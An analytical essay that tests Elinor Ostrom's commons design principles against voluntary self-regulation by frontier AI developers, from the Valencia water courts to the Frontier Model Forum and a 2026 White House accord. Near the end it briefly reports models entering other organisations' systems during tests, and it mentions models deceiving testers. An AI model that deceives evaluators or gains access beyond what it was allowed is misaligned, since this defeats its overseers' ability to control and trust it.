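# Ostrom's principles for governing commons, tested on self-regulation by frontier AI developers

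## Ostrom's eight conditions and the evidence for them

Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012) was an American political scientist who studied how people manage shared resources, such as pastures, forests, fishing grounds and irrigation canals. She found that the users of such a resource can sometimes keep it productive for centuries under rules they write and enforce themselves, without dividing it into private property or having a government run it. She won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences for this work in 2009, and was the first woman to receive it. She drew eight conditions, which she called design principles, from the cases that lasted.

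Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, write some of their own rules. They have founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and made public promises about safety. In September 2026, press reports described plans for a joint standards authority. Ostrom's principles offer one way to judge whether this self-regulation is likely to last. But she derived them from studies of villages and canals, so their value here depends largely on how strong the evidence for them is and how widely it applies.

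### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's reply

Ostrom was replying to a famous argument that people will ruin whatever they share. *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) describes a pasture open to all, where each herdsman decides whether to add one more animal. He keeps all the proceeds from selling it, a gain of nearly +1, but all the herdsmen share the loss from the extra grazing, so his part of that loss is only a fraction of −1. He therefore adds the animal, then another, and every other herdsman reasons the same way. Hardin concluded, "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all." He applied the same reasoning to pollution, where people put something into a shared river or sky instead of taking something out.

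Hardin's remedy was private property for resources that people can fence. For air and water, which nobody can easily fence, he wanted laws or taxes. He called this "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by the majority of those affected. A decade later, he saw only two solutions, private enterprise or socialism, as Ostrom recounted in *Governing the Commons* (1990).

Ostrom examined the argument by writing it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Two herders share a meadow that can feed a fixed number of animals. If each grazes half that number, each earns 10 units of profit. If both graze as many as they can sell, each earns 0. If only one overgrazes, he earns 11 and the other loses 1. Each herder therefore does better by overgrazing, whatever the other does (11 instead of 10, or 0 instead of −1), so both overgraze and earn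 nothing.

If an outside authority fines overgrazers 2 units, overgrazing earns 9 against a restrained neighbour and −2 against another overgrazer, so restraint becomes the better choice. This standard model assumes that the authority makes no mistakes and costs nothing to run. Ostrom also considered an authority that catches an overgrazer with probability *p* and wrongly fines a restrained herder with probability *q*. With her payoffs, restraint pays only if 10 − 2*q* exceeds 11 − 2*p*, so *p* must exceed *q* by more than one half. An authority equally accurate about both kinds of herder would have to be right more than three times in four.

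Ostrom accepted that people sometimes get stuck in this way, but she objected to treating their constraints as fixed. The prisoners in the dilemma cannot change the rules because they are in jail, whereas neighbours who share a meadow can talk, agree on limits and hire a guard.

Her reply also depends on a distinction economists make between goods, based on how hard it is to keep people from using them and whether one person's use leaves less for others.

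| | One person's use leaves less for others | One person's use takes nothing from others |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to exclude users | Common-pool resource (a fishing ground, a groundwater basin) | Public good (street lighting, national defence) |
| Easy to exclude users | Private good (a loaf of bread) | Club good (a subscription television channel) |

Users of a common-pool resource have to stop one another from taking too much, which Ostrom called the appropriation problem, and get one another to build and maintain the resource, which is the provision problem. A public good creates only the provision problem, since nobody can use it up.

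None of this settles who owns a resource or what rules apply to it. Under open access, anyone may take as much as they like, while in a governed commons a limited group uses the resource under rules. Hardin's pasture was open access. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) says that research on the commons exists to correct the error of treating all shared ownership as open access.

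### The irrigation courts of Valencia

Ostrom and her colleagues at Indiana University collected case studies of shared resources by anthropologists, historians and others. They kept those that were based on long fieldwork and described the resource, its users, their rules and the results. Some of the oldest institutions in these studies govern irrigation around Valencia, in eastern Spain, where rain is scarce and unreliable. In 1435, 84 farmers from two canals met there to approve written regulations. The regulations covered who had rights to water, how to share it in good and bad years, who would maintain the canals, how to choose officials and what fines rule-breakers would pay.

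The right to water goes with the land. When water is low, as it usually is, the farmers along a canal irrigate in a fixed order from its head to its tail. When his turn comes, a farmer opens his gate and takes as much as his crops need, provided he wastes none. If he is not ready when the water arrives, he waits for the next round. In a severe drought, the crops in greatest need come first instead.

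Ditch-riders patrol the canals and work for the syndic, the canal's chief executive. The farmers elect the syndic every two or three years, and he must farm land on the canal himself. The farmers also watch each other with almost no effort, because the next man in line is already waiting near his gate for his neighbour to finish.

Disputes go to the Tribunal de las Aguas, a water court that has met for centuries on Thursday mornings outside the Apostles' Door of Valencia's cathedral. The court is made up of the syndics of seven canals. Many onlookers attend, but no lawyers take part. A presiding officer questions the parties, and the syndics decide on the spot under the rules of the canal involved. The syndic of that canal does not take part in the decision.

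The surviving books of fines come from Castellón, a nearby district with a very similar system. They list 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. The syndic kept two-thirds of each fine and the accuser got the other third, so both had a reason to act. The regulations allowed heavy fines, but the officials usually charged a few pennies at most, depending on the offence, the state of the economy and probably what the offender could afford. Two-thirds of the people fined in a year never appeared in the book again.

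Ostrom used these books to estimate roughly how often farmers stole water. About 1,000 irrigators each had some 25 chances a year to take water illegally, or 25,000 chances in total. About 200 thefts were recorded, a rate of 0.8 per cent. The guards must have missed some thefts, but even if they missed three in four, the rate would be only a little over 3 per cent.

To explain why farmers obey rules and report each other, Ostrom borrowed an idea from the political scientist Margaret Levi, who had studied taxpayers. People willingly keep to a rule as long as they believe that most others do too, and the threat of punishment helps to sustain that belief. On this account, a farmer benefits from watching his neighbours because he learns whether he can safely go on obeying. A small fine is enough for someone who broke a rule in a desperate week, and a large one might turn him against the whole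 arrangement. Penalties have to rise for someone who cheats repeatedly, because he threatens the arrangement itself.

### The eight principles

The rules in Ostrom's long-lived cases differed greatly from place to place, even between neighbouring Spanish districts. She therefore looked for features that the institutions had in common behind their particular rules, and found these:

1. Clearly defined boundaries: everyone knows who may use the resource and where the resource ends. In the Swiss village of Törbel, an outsider who bought land did not thereby gain any right to the common pasture.
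2. Congruence between rules and local conditions: limits on what people take suit the particular resource and match what they must contribute in labour, materials or money. A citizen of Törbel may send no more cows to the summer pasture than he can feed through the winter, and his share of the maintenance work usually depends on the size of his herd.
3. Collective-choice arrangements: most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
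4. Monitoring: the people who check the resource and the behaviour of its users are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Graduated sanctions: someone who breaks a rule is likely to face a penalty that depends on the seriousness and context of the offence. In the Japanese mountain villages that Ostrom described, penalties ran from a gift of sake to the patrolman up to banishment.
6. Conflict-resolution mechanisms: users and officials have quick, cheap and local ways to settle disputes.
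7. Minimal recognition of rights to organise: outside governments do not challenge the users' right to set up their own institutions. When Nepal nationalised its forests, villagers who felt that they had lost control of them began to overuse them, and in 1978 the government changed course.
8. Nested enterprises: where the resource belongs to a larger system, small bodies work inside larger ones. Nine irrigation associations in the Philippines each run their own finances, while a joint board decides when to rebuild the dam that they share.

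The eighth applies only to larger and more complex resources, so a single village can do without it.

Twenty years later three researchers, also at Indiana University, proposed a revised list. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, split three of the principles in two, because the halves can come apart:

- Boundaries become user boundaries (1A), which separate legitimate users from everyone else, and resource boundaries (1B), which mark the resource off from its surroundings. A village can know exactly who may fish and still have no way to say where its fish stock ends.
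- Congruence becomes a fit between the rules and local social and environmental conditions (2A), and a proportion between what users get out and what they put in (2B).
- Monitoring becomes watching the users (4A) and watching the condition of the resource (4B). The monitors answer to the users in both cases.

The other five principles stay as Ostrom wrote them.

### How well the evidence supports them

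Ostrom was the first to test the principles, by comparing 14 cases or groups of cases, of which she judged six robust, three fragile and five failures. The robust ones had every principle that applied to them, and no failure had more than three. Half of this comparison is circular, as she acknowledged, because she had derived the principles from long-lived institutions that she had picked for their endurance. The failures are more informative, and so are three groundwater basins in southern California that appear in the comparison twice. While their users were racing each other to pump, the basins had only two of the eight principles: a way to resolve conflicts and a recognised right to organise. After the users negotiated limits, the basins had all eight, and the arrangements had lasted 30 to 40 years when Ostrom wrote. The geology was the same in both periods, so it cannot explain the difference,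 but many other things may have changed.

Cox and colleagues then gathered 91 studies published after Ostrom's book and rated each from 1 (highly unsupportive of the principles) to 5 (highly supportive). The average rating was 3.73. The nine purely theoretical studies were the least supportive, with a median of 2, while the three types of empirical study had medians of 3.5 or higher.

For 77 separate cases from the detailed studies, they also recorded whether the community had succeeded and whether each principle was present, where the source made it clear. For this count they split monitoring into whether monitors existed and whether the monitors answered to the users, which differs from the split they later proposed. The last column below is the number of cases that fit Ostrom's theory (successes with the feature and failures without it) divided by the number that do not.

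| Feature | Successes that had it | Failures that had it | Fitting cases per contrary case |
|---|---|---|---|
| User boundaries | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 | 5.3 |
| Resource boundaries | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 | 2.2 |
| Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 | 5.0 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 | 10.0 |
| Collective choice | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 | 2.8 |
| Monitors exist | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 | 3.8 |
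| Monitors answer to users | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 | 11.7 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 | 2.3 |
| Conflict resolution | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 | 3.2 |
| Recognised right to organise | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 | 2.2 |
| Nested enterprises | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 | 2.0 |

Every feature is more common among the successes, and all the associations except the one for nested enterprises (p = 0.065) are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The differences are largest for accountable monitors and proportionate benefits, each present in only one failure. Nested enterprises and a recognised right to organise distinguish successes from failures poorly, since most of the failures had them too.

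These are correlations among cases that researchers chose to write about, and nobody knows how well those cases represent the world's commons. A researcher who has read Ostrom may also be more likely to notice her principles in a village that is doing well. However, the 31 studies that never mentioned the principles supported them slightly more than the 60 that set out to evaluate them (an average of 3.97 against 3.60), which is some evidence against this bias, though the difference was not statistically significant.

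The state of a commons can also affect which institutions its users set up. Cox and colleagues describe a study of 95 community forests in India in which the forests with guards were in worse condition. The researchers attributed this to villagers hiring guards when their forest is already in trouble. Prosperity could also make it easier for a community to pay for a court or hold regular meetings, in which case these institutions would be a result of success rather than its cause.

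Testing the features one at a time does not show whether they work alone or together. In *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016) examined this using 69 of the same cases, covering forests, irrigation systems and fisheries. They recoded the cases in teams of three and applied a stricter standard for success, requiring both a resource in good condition and users free of serious conflict. Thirty-nine cases succeeded. These had an average of 8.7 of the eleven features, compared with 4.3 for the others. Among cases with fewer than six features, 30 per cent of the irrigation systems, 20 per cent of the forests and none of the fisheries succeeded. Among those with more than nine, the success rates were 86, 83 and 100 per cent respectively.

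They then used qualitative comparative analysis, a method based on Boolean algebra that searches for combinations of conditions associated with an outcome. It needs complete information, which only 27 cases had. Among those cases, four combinations were associated with success, each containing nine or ten of the eleven features. For example, one left out collective choice and the recognised right to organise, and another left out graduated sanctions and the fit between rules and local conditions.

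I would not lean hard on the details.

The combinations changed when Baggio and colleagues filled the gaps in the other 42 cases, first by treating every missing feature as absent and then as present. For 13 of the 20 fisheries, there was no information on whether the monitors were accountable. Their coding also disagreed in places with that of Cox and colleagues, though both teams read about the same communities. However, across all three kinds of resource, both halves of the congruence principle, rules that fit local conditions and benefits in proportion to contributions, were common in the successes and rare in the failures. The importance of other features seemed to depend on the resource, with user boundaries mattering most for fish, which move around, and monitoring mattering more for forests and irrigation.

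### Whether every principle is necessary

Ostrom called her list of eight principles "still quite speculative" and wrote that she was "not yet willing" to argue that they were necessary, although she expected later research to identify a necessary set with much the same core. People nevertheless often present the eight as requirements that any successful commons must meet.

The later counts do not support the stronger claim. Six of the 26 successes in the 2010 review lacked collective choice, and four of 17 lacked graduated sanctions. Only the fit between rules and local conditions was present in every success, and that finding rests on 20 cases. Well-described exceptions also include herding groups in the Sahel, which share overlapping zones without firm boundaries and negotiate access as they go. In another, villagers in the Nkayi district of Zimbabwe preferred spending time reaching consensus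 over water to imposing penalties, and relied on ties of family, work and church.

Cox and colleagues recommend reading the principles as statements of probability. Baggio and colleagues make a narrower claim of necessity, that a commons needs some cluster of principles and the resource determines which. On either reading, one missing principle is weak evidence that an institution will fail. Lacking five or more is stronger evidence, since all the failed institutions Ostrom studied lacked at least that many.

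It is much less certain how far any of this applies outside small communities. The people in Ostrom's long-lived cases lived side by side, expected their grandchildren to inherit the land, and did not differ greatly in wealth or skills. Some critics think these social conditions explain much of the groups' success. The political scientists Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor, for instance, argued that the successful groups were communities of "mutually vulnerable actors", and that this explains why they could satisfy the principles. There is also little research on new institutions. *An Analysis of the Global Applicability of Ostrom's Design Principles* (Gari, Newton and colleagues, 2017) lists their performance among the gaps in earlier reviews.

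Cox and colleagues did not analyse large systems that are not communities. They thought it plausible that proportionate costs and benefits, collective choice, conflict resolution and nesting would still help at a larger scale. But they expected the best arrangements for common-pool resources and public goods to differ, so the principles can be applied with confidence only once the kind of good is known.

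## What frontier AI developers hold in common

Ostrom's principles are meant for people who share a resource, and it is not obvious what frontier AI developers share. Each company owns its models, pays for its own computing power and competes with the others for customers. Three shared resources are still plausible: knowledge about how to make AI safe, the trust of the public and of politicians, and the world's margin of safety against a catastrophe. They differ in how hard it is to exclude anyone and in whether one company's use leaves less for the rest, so they create different problems.

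### Knowledge, trust and the margin of safety

If one developer finds a reliable way to tell when a model is deceiving its testers, every other developer can use the method and the first still has it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists other knowledge that developers could share, including evaluation metrics and reports of accidents and near misses. The problem with such knowledge is provision, because a developer that pays for the research gets only part of the benefit, and each would rather wait for the others to pay.

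A developer can at first keep a finding secret, or share it only with fellow members of an industry body, which makes it a club good. Once somebody publishes the finding, it becomes a public good. Garrido-Merchán, following later work by Ostrom and Charlotte Hess, argues that knowledge can still form a commons, because the infrastructure that stores it and the labour that maintains it are limited. The staff who run a shared database of incidents are limited in this way, but the lessons in it are not.

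Trust is different, because one company can damage it for all of them. Management researchers say that an industry has a "reputation commons" when people cannot judge one firm independently of its rivals. A developer cannot opt out of its industry's reputation, and an accident at one company can leave less trust for the others, so trust meets both tests for a common-pool resource. The parallel with a pasture is loose, because a herder takes the grass on purpose, whereas a company that skimps on testing saves money and risks damaging trust later. The appropriation problem for developers is to stop one another from taking that risk.

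The margin of safety is harder to classify. Angle Journal's *Global risk the wildfire in the commons* (2015) treats the reduction of global risk as a public good, which we should expect the world to undersupply. This is clearly right in one sense, since one person's safety takes nothing from anyone else's. But the risks that developers create add up. Suppose each of five developers independently runs a 0.1 per cent chance a year of causing a global catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.999⁵, or just under 0.5 per cent. If the world could accept at most 0.5 per cent a year, these five would use up almost all of it, and a sixth developer with the same risk would push the total over the limit.

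Clean air has the same two properties. One person's breathing leaves plenty for others, but the atmosphere can absorb only so much smoke. In climate policy, some researchers propose expressing this kind of limit as a fixed long-term budget for carbon emissions. Nobody has agreed on a comparable budget for AI risk, or on how to measure the risk each developer adds.

| Candidate | Hard to exclude developers? | Does one developer's use leave less? | Kind of good | Main problem |
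|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety knowledge | Yes, once somebody publishes it | No | Public good | Provision |
| Public and political trust | Yes | Yes, if carelessness leads to an accident | Common-pool resource | Appropriation |
| Margin of safety | Yes | Yes, as far as there is a limit on total risk | Common-pool resource, though the resulting safety is a public good | Both: restraint is appropriation, safety work is provision |

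These classifications are inferences from the definitions. They suggest that the principles, which Ostrom drew from common-pool resources, fit trust and the margin of safety more directly than they fit safety knowledge.

### How one firm's accident affects its rivals

Of the three candidates, trust has the most direct evidence, though that evidence comes from another industry. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, studied 92 accidents at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, each of which injured or killed someone. They followed the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations. For each accident, they estimated how a firm's shares should have moved given the overall market, then added up the differences between the expected and actual movements over five days. A fall below the expected price means investors expected the accident to cost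 the firm money, for example through lost sales or stricter regulation.

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Barnett and King left it out of their sample because it was so extreme, and compared the smaller accidents before and after it. Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3 per cent, and between Bhopal and the end of 1989 by about 1.1 per cent. From 1990, when the industry's self-regulatory programme was under way, the effect was negligible. The firms that had the accidents lost about 1 per cent on average over the whole period, so in the late 1980s a rival's accident lowered a firm's share price roughly as much as an average accident of its own.

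The effect also occurs outside the chemical industry. Barnett and King cite a 1985 study in which a recall by one drug company lowered the share prices of 50 rivals by 1 per cent. The study also found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the recalling firm. *Banks' Reputation Commons* applies the same reasoning to banking.

How the chemical firms reduced the damage matters for AI. After 1989, accidents at member firms did less harm to the rest of the industry, but members were no better protected than non-members against accidents elsewhere. In effect, each member contained the damage from its own accidents, which also benefited companies that had never joined. Barnett and King suggest that members achieved this by communicating better with the public, whether or not they had become safer. Earlier research had found that members cut their pollution no faster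 than other firms.

So firms can protect their shared reputation without making anyone safer. If AI developers work together to maintain public trust, continued trust is weak evidence about the margin of safety.

The study gives good evidence that accidents at one firm harm others. The rise after Bhopal is less certain, because only about 4 per cent of the roughly 31,000 observations (one firm's share price after one accident) come from before it. The later decline is hardest to interpret, because Barnett and King had no comparison industry that suffered a similar crisis and then failed to organise. They did check whether investors were simply forgetting Bhopal, and found no significant effect of time. It would be unwise to apply the percentages to AI, partly because accidents at large companies did less harm to rivals than accidents at small ones, and several frontier developers are very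 large.

### A game of five firms

A herders' dilemma with more players can model the appropriation problem. Five firms each decide whether to show restraint, for instance by delaying a risky release. A firm that shows restraint loses 3 units, and each of the five firms, including that one, gains 1. The table shows what a firm earns under these invented numbers.

| Other firms that show restraint | If this firm shows restraint | If it does not |
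|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |

A firm earns 2 more by not restraining itself, whatever the others do, because it saves 3 and loses only its own benefit of 1. If none of the five firms restrains itself, each earns 0, but if all of them do, each earns 2. If one firm cheats while the other four comply, it earns 4 and each of the four earns 1. If a second firm cheats, the remaining three break even. A guaranteed penalty of more than 2 would remove the incentive to cheat.

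Suppose one firm's restraint costs it *c* and benefits each of the *n* firms, itself included, by *b*. The dilemma arises whenever *c* is greater than *b* but less than *nb*. Felstead describes frontier developers similarly, saying that fierce competition pushes each to cut back on safety, although all might be better off if they cooperated. But nobody has measured *b* and *c*. If customers would pay enough for safer models, *b* could exceed *c*, and each firm would show restraint out of self-interest.

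The game also assumes that each firm's restraint adds the same benefit however many others join in. That is reasonable for trust, since each accident avoided helps, but it may be wrong for a catastrophe that a single careless firm could cause. Suppose each firm gets a benefit of 5 if all five show restraint, and nothing otherwise. Each firm still earns 2 when all comply, but a firm that cheats now gets 0, so no firm has a reason to break a complete agreement. However, a firm that complies when even one other does not loses 3, so any firm that doubts the others should stop too. Compliance in this version depends on confidence in the other firms, which is close to what Levi thought kept taxpayers honest and Ostrom thought kept irrigators honest. The real situation probably has elements of both versions.

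### The argument for applying the principles

The argument for using Ostrom's principles here has four premises:

1. The principles help because they solve a problem of cooperation, and not because of anything special about water or grass.
2. That problem has much the same structure at a global scale as at a local one.
3. Frontier AI developers face a problem with this structure.
4. The remaining differences call for changes to the principles, but not for abandoning them.

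Ostrom came to support the first premise. *Generalizing the core design principles for the efficacy of groups* (Wilson, Ostrom and Cox, 2013) derives the principles from evolutionary theory and extends them to many kinds of groups. The reasoning is roughly that individuals who exploit their own group can do better than its other members, but cooperative groups do better than uncooperative ones. Monitoring, penalties and other rules that stop people from profiting at one another's expense therefore help the group. Case studies in this line of research cover three educational settings and two neighbourhood groups. In each, the groups that followed the principles more closely did better, though the researchers needed additional principles to explain all the variation.

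A school is very different from an industry, and pupils are not trying to put one another out of business. But fishermen who share a bay also compete, so rivalry alone does not rule out Ostrom's principles.

On the second premise, *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* argues that many local and global problems are alike in substance and share the same underlying logic, so the principles of successful cooperation should be similar. The five-firm game supports the third premise as far as its assumptions hold.

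The fourth premise depends mainly on *Design principles for global commons* (Stern, 2011), which considers both global resources and the risks of new technologies. Stern identified six traits that Ostrom's local commons tend to share and global ones lack. The last column below is an inference about frontier AI, with the developers as the users, and is not part of Stern's comparison.

| Trait | Local commons | Global commons | Frontier AI |
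|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Local to regional | Global | Global |
| Number of users | Tens to a few thousand | Millions or billions | A handful of developers |
| Cause of the damage | Users extract the resource on purpose | By-product of other activities | By-product of building and releasing models |
| Who suffers from the damage | Mainly the users | Largely other people, including later generations | Largely people outside the companies |
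| Culture and institutions | Shared | Varied | Similar within a country, less so between countries |
| Learning from experience | Feasible | Limited | Feasible for small failures |

Frontier AI has few developers. As a group, they are closer in size to a Swiss village sharing a pasture than to everyone who shares the climate, which should make it easier to negotiate rules and watch for breaches. In most other respects, frontier AI looks like a global commons.

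Stern concluded that most of Ostrom's principles still apply. The exception is the first, since Stern saw no sense in drawing boundaries around a global resource or its users, and Stern was unsure about fitting rules to ecological conditions. Three other principles needed new wording:

- Participation in making the rules should extend beyond the users to the range of people with an interest in the resource or affected by its use.
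- Monitors should be independent of the users and answer to everyone affected. The biggest users have the best information about what they do, but also a reason to under-report it.
- Higher authorities should do more than permit self-government. They should delegate power where necessary and help with knowledge and other resources.

Stern added four principles: to invest in science, to combine scientific analysis with broad public deliberation, to plan for institutions to change, and to use several types of institution together.

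Two of these points need adjusting for AI. Boundaries are more useful here than Stern implies, because people can list the frontier developers even though nobody can draw a boundary around the risk. Cox and colleagues distinguished these as user boundaries and resource boundaries. Stern's change to the monitoring principle raises the standard considerably, because inspectors who answered only to the developers could satisfy Ostrom's version but not Stern's.

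Stern's list rests on weaker evidence than Ostrom's. It draws on research into climate, energy and pollution, and Stern acknowledged that too few global commons have been governed successfully to derive principles the way Ostrom did.

### Victims, speed and irreversible harm

An irrigator who steals water harms the neighbours who elect the water court's judges, but an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people with no seat in any industry body. In the game, if restraint cost each firm 6 instead of 3, universal restraint would leave every firm with −1, and the five firms would do better to agree on no restraint. This would be true even if each firm's restraint were worth 100 to the rest of the world. Ostrom's principles help a group pursue its members' shared interest, so in this case they would help a harmful agreement last.

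One reply is that harm to outsiders also hurts the firms, through lawsuits, lost customers and new laws. The share prices of chemical firms give this some support, and Stern cites research on companies that accept costly environmental practices to protect their reputation. But these pressures work only if outsiders can see the harm and trace it to the industry. Stern's solution, to give affected people a part in making the rules, is more complete. It also implies that the developers cannot manage this commons adequately by themselves.

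The speed of change is another difficulty. Users of local commons can learn from experience because the resource recovers within a human lifetime and behaves much the same from year to year. But companies replace frontier models so often that a rule suited to one generation may not suit the next.

Fast change can also weaken the incentive to keep an agreement. Suppose the five firms play their original game repeatedly, and if one cheats, all of them abandon restraint for good. Cheating then earns a firm 4 once and nothing afterwards, while complying earns 2 in every round. If *r* is the chance of another round, complying earns 2/(1 − *r*) in total on average, which is at least as much as cheating earns only when *r* is one half or more. A firm that expects the race to end soon, perhaps because it expects to win, has less reason to comply.

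Stern's principle of planning for change is sensible advice for AI developers. Their agreement can set dates for revising its own rules, and a handful of companies can meet more easily than a few hundred farmers. But there is little evidence that this works at the pace of AI development, since most of Ostrom's successful institutions had decades or centuries to adjust.

The most serious objection is that some harm is irreversible. A village that sets its grazing limit too high can lower it the following year. Stern points out that carbon dioxide goes on warming the climate for at least a thousand years and that extinct species never return. We also have only one planet, so nobody can learn from a failure elsewhere. *Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) had already counted large resources that depend on international cooperation among the hardest to manage. The P2P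 Foundation's *Design Principles for Global Commons* includes the single planet in its summary of the challenges that paper identified.

*The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) argues that the best case for precaution against rare catastrophes rests more on people's inability to learn from experience than on uncertainty about the risk. On this view, AI developers should agree on rules before a disaster, unlike the chemical industry, which organised in response to Bhopal. A limited AI accident might also lead developers to organise, but a global catastrophe could not do so in time, if at all.

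Defenders of the principles can answer that institutions learn from small failures as well as large ones. Developers can learn which inspections miss things and which penalties firms ignore, and the exchange of incident reports that Felstead proposes would help. This answer is reasonable for frequent, minor failures but much less convincing for a catastrophe, because an institution can handle small accidents well and still be unprepared for a kind of failure it has never met. The water thefts in Castellón did little damage at their low rate, but a single breach of an AI agreement might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Ostrom's long-lived cases don't resolve this problem, because communities that lasted for centuries never suffered a loss that ended them.

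### How researchers have applied Ostrom to AI

Most recent research that applies Ostrom's ideas to AI is about AI that people build or own in common, rather than self-regulation by developers. Garrido-Merchán classifies such projects by what they share (data, computing power, models, knowledge or energy) and by which of the eight principles they apply. Examples include member-owned data cooperatives, publicly funded European supercomputers, and BigScience, a research collaboration that produced openly licensed language models. Contributors to these projects share an asset that they want to maintain, whereas rival developers mainly share things that their own activities could damage.

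Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, applies Ostrom's principles within companies and other economic institutions. The aim is to change incentives so that AI agents and human employees serve the organisation's goals instead of their own narrower ones. Felstead does examine agreements between frontier developers, but mainly as a question of American antitrust law.

*Institutional Analysis of Nanotechnology Innovation Network, Phoenix, AZ, USA* (Bernstein, 2013) comes closer in one respect, as a precedent for treating the risks of a new technology as a commons. It analysed about 400 organisations as participants in a commons dilemma over the future risks and benefits of nanotechnology. But a large regional network is quite unlike a few companies competing worldwide, so any judgement of how far agreements among frontier developers meet Ostrom's principles must rest mainly on the agreements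 themselves and on how the companies behave under them.

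## The voluntary agreements among frontier AI developers

Between July 2023 and December 2026, frontier AI developers founded one industry body, began planning another and backed five sets of safety promises. None of these arrangements is legally binding. Two date from the same week in July 2023, when the companies made promises to the American government and then founded the industry body.

### The White House promises of 2023 and the Frontier Model Forum

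On 21 July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight promises at President Joe Biden's White House. They promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release, partly with outside experts, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to make it easy for outsiders to report flaws. The other four promises were to label AI-generated content, publish what models can and cannot do, study AI's harms to society, and use AI on problems such as disease and climate change.

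The promises covered only models more powerful than the best then available, which included OpenAI's GPT-4, and were to last until laws covering much the same issues took effect. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. No one was assigned to check whether the companies kept their promises, and there was no penalty for breaking them.

One promise was to set up or join a forum for developing shared safety standards. Five days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit organisation. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The FMF has three mandates:

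- to identify best practices for frontier AI safety and support the development of standards
- to advance safety science and independent research
- to help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information.

Only developers of frontier models can join the FMF. Its members fund it through fees, and a board of their representatives governs it, so the people who oversee it work for the companies whose conduct it is concerned with.

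The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) does much of its work through written guidance, which members do not have to follow. It has workstreams on biological, cyber and nuclear risks, on the security of AI systems and on safety frameworks, and it publishes issue briefs and technical reports. It also has an arrangement for members to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. Its AI Safety Fund, a small but direct response to the provision problem, pays outside researchers. The four founders and several philanthropic donors started the fund in October 2023 with a little over $10 million.

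### The Seoul commitments and safety frameworks

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments went further than the 2023 promises because they required each company to decide in advance when a model would be too dangerous to release. Sixteen companies agreed to them on 21 May 2024 at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. The group included all six members of the FMF, Elon Musk's xAI, Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and Zhipu AI of China. Four more companies joined later, including the chipmaker Nvidia.

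Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to cover these steps:

1. The company assesses the risks of a model throughout its life, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training.
2. It sets thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it reduced them adequately.
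3. It explains how it will keep risks below those thresholds.
4. It sets out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme case, if it cannot bring the risk back down, it will not develop or deploy the model at all.

The companies also promised to assign internal responsibility for these commitments and to be open about how they carried them out, unless publication would increase the risks or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They agreed to explain what part, if any, outsiders such as governments and academics played in assessing their models.

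A typical threshold is the point at which a model could give someone with only basic scientific training substantial help towards making a biological weapon. The company tests its models for that ability. If a model has or may have it, the company strengthens its defences against theft of the weights and adds safeguards that block dangerous requests. Anthropic had already published a framework of this kind in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind a few days before the summit.

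Each company sets its own thresholds, though it may consult governments, and judges for itself whether a model has reached one. Because each threshold applies to only one company's models, the thresholds don't limit the total risk that the developers create together. The commitments are voluntary, and they created no inspector or penalties.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September 2026, after a meeting with President Donald Trump, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a two-page document at the White House. Duball calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" here simply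 means AI.

The document deals mainly with how a company should organise its own oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and are also meant to ensure that models do not hack into systems or gain access in unintended ways.
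2. An internal team checks that these controls are working and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The passage on hacking was written after a series of accidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems during tests, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own.

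The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but committed to them regardless. The agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, and the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves, partly because their models are so complex that outsiders would find them hard to inspect.

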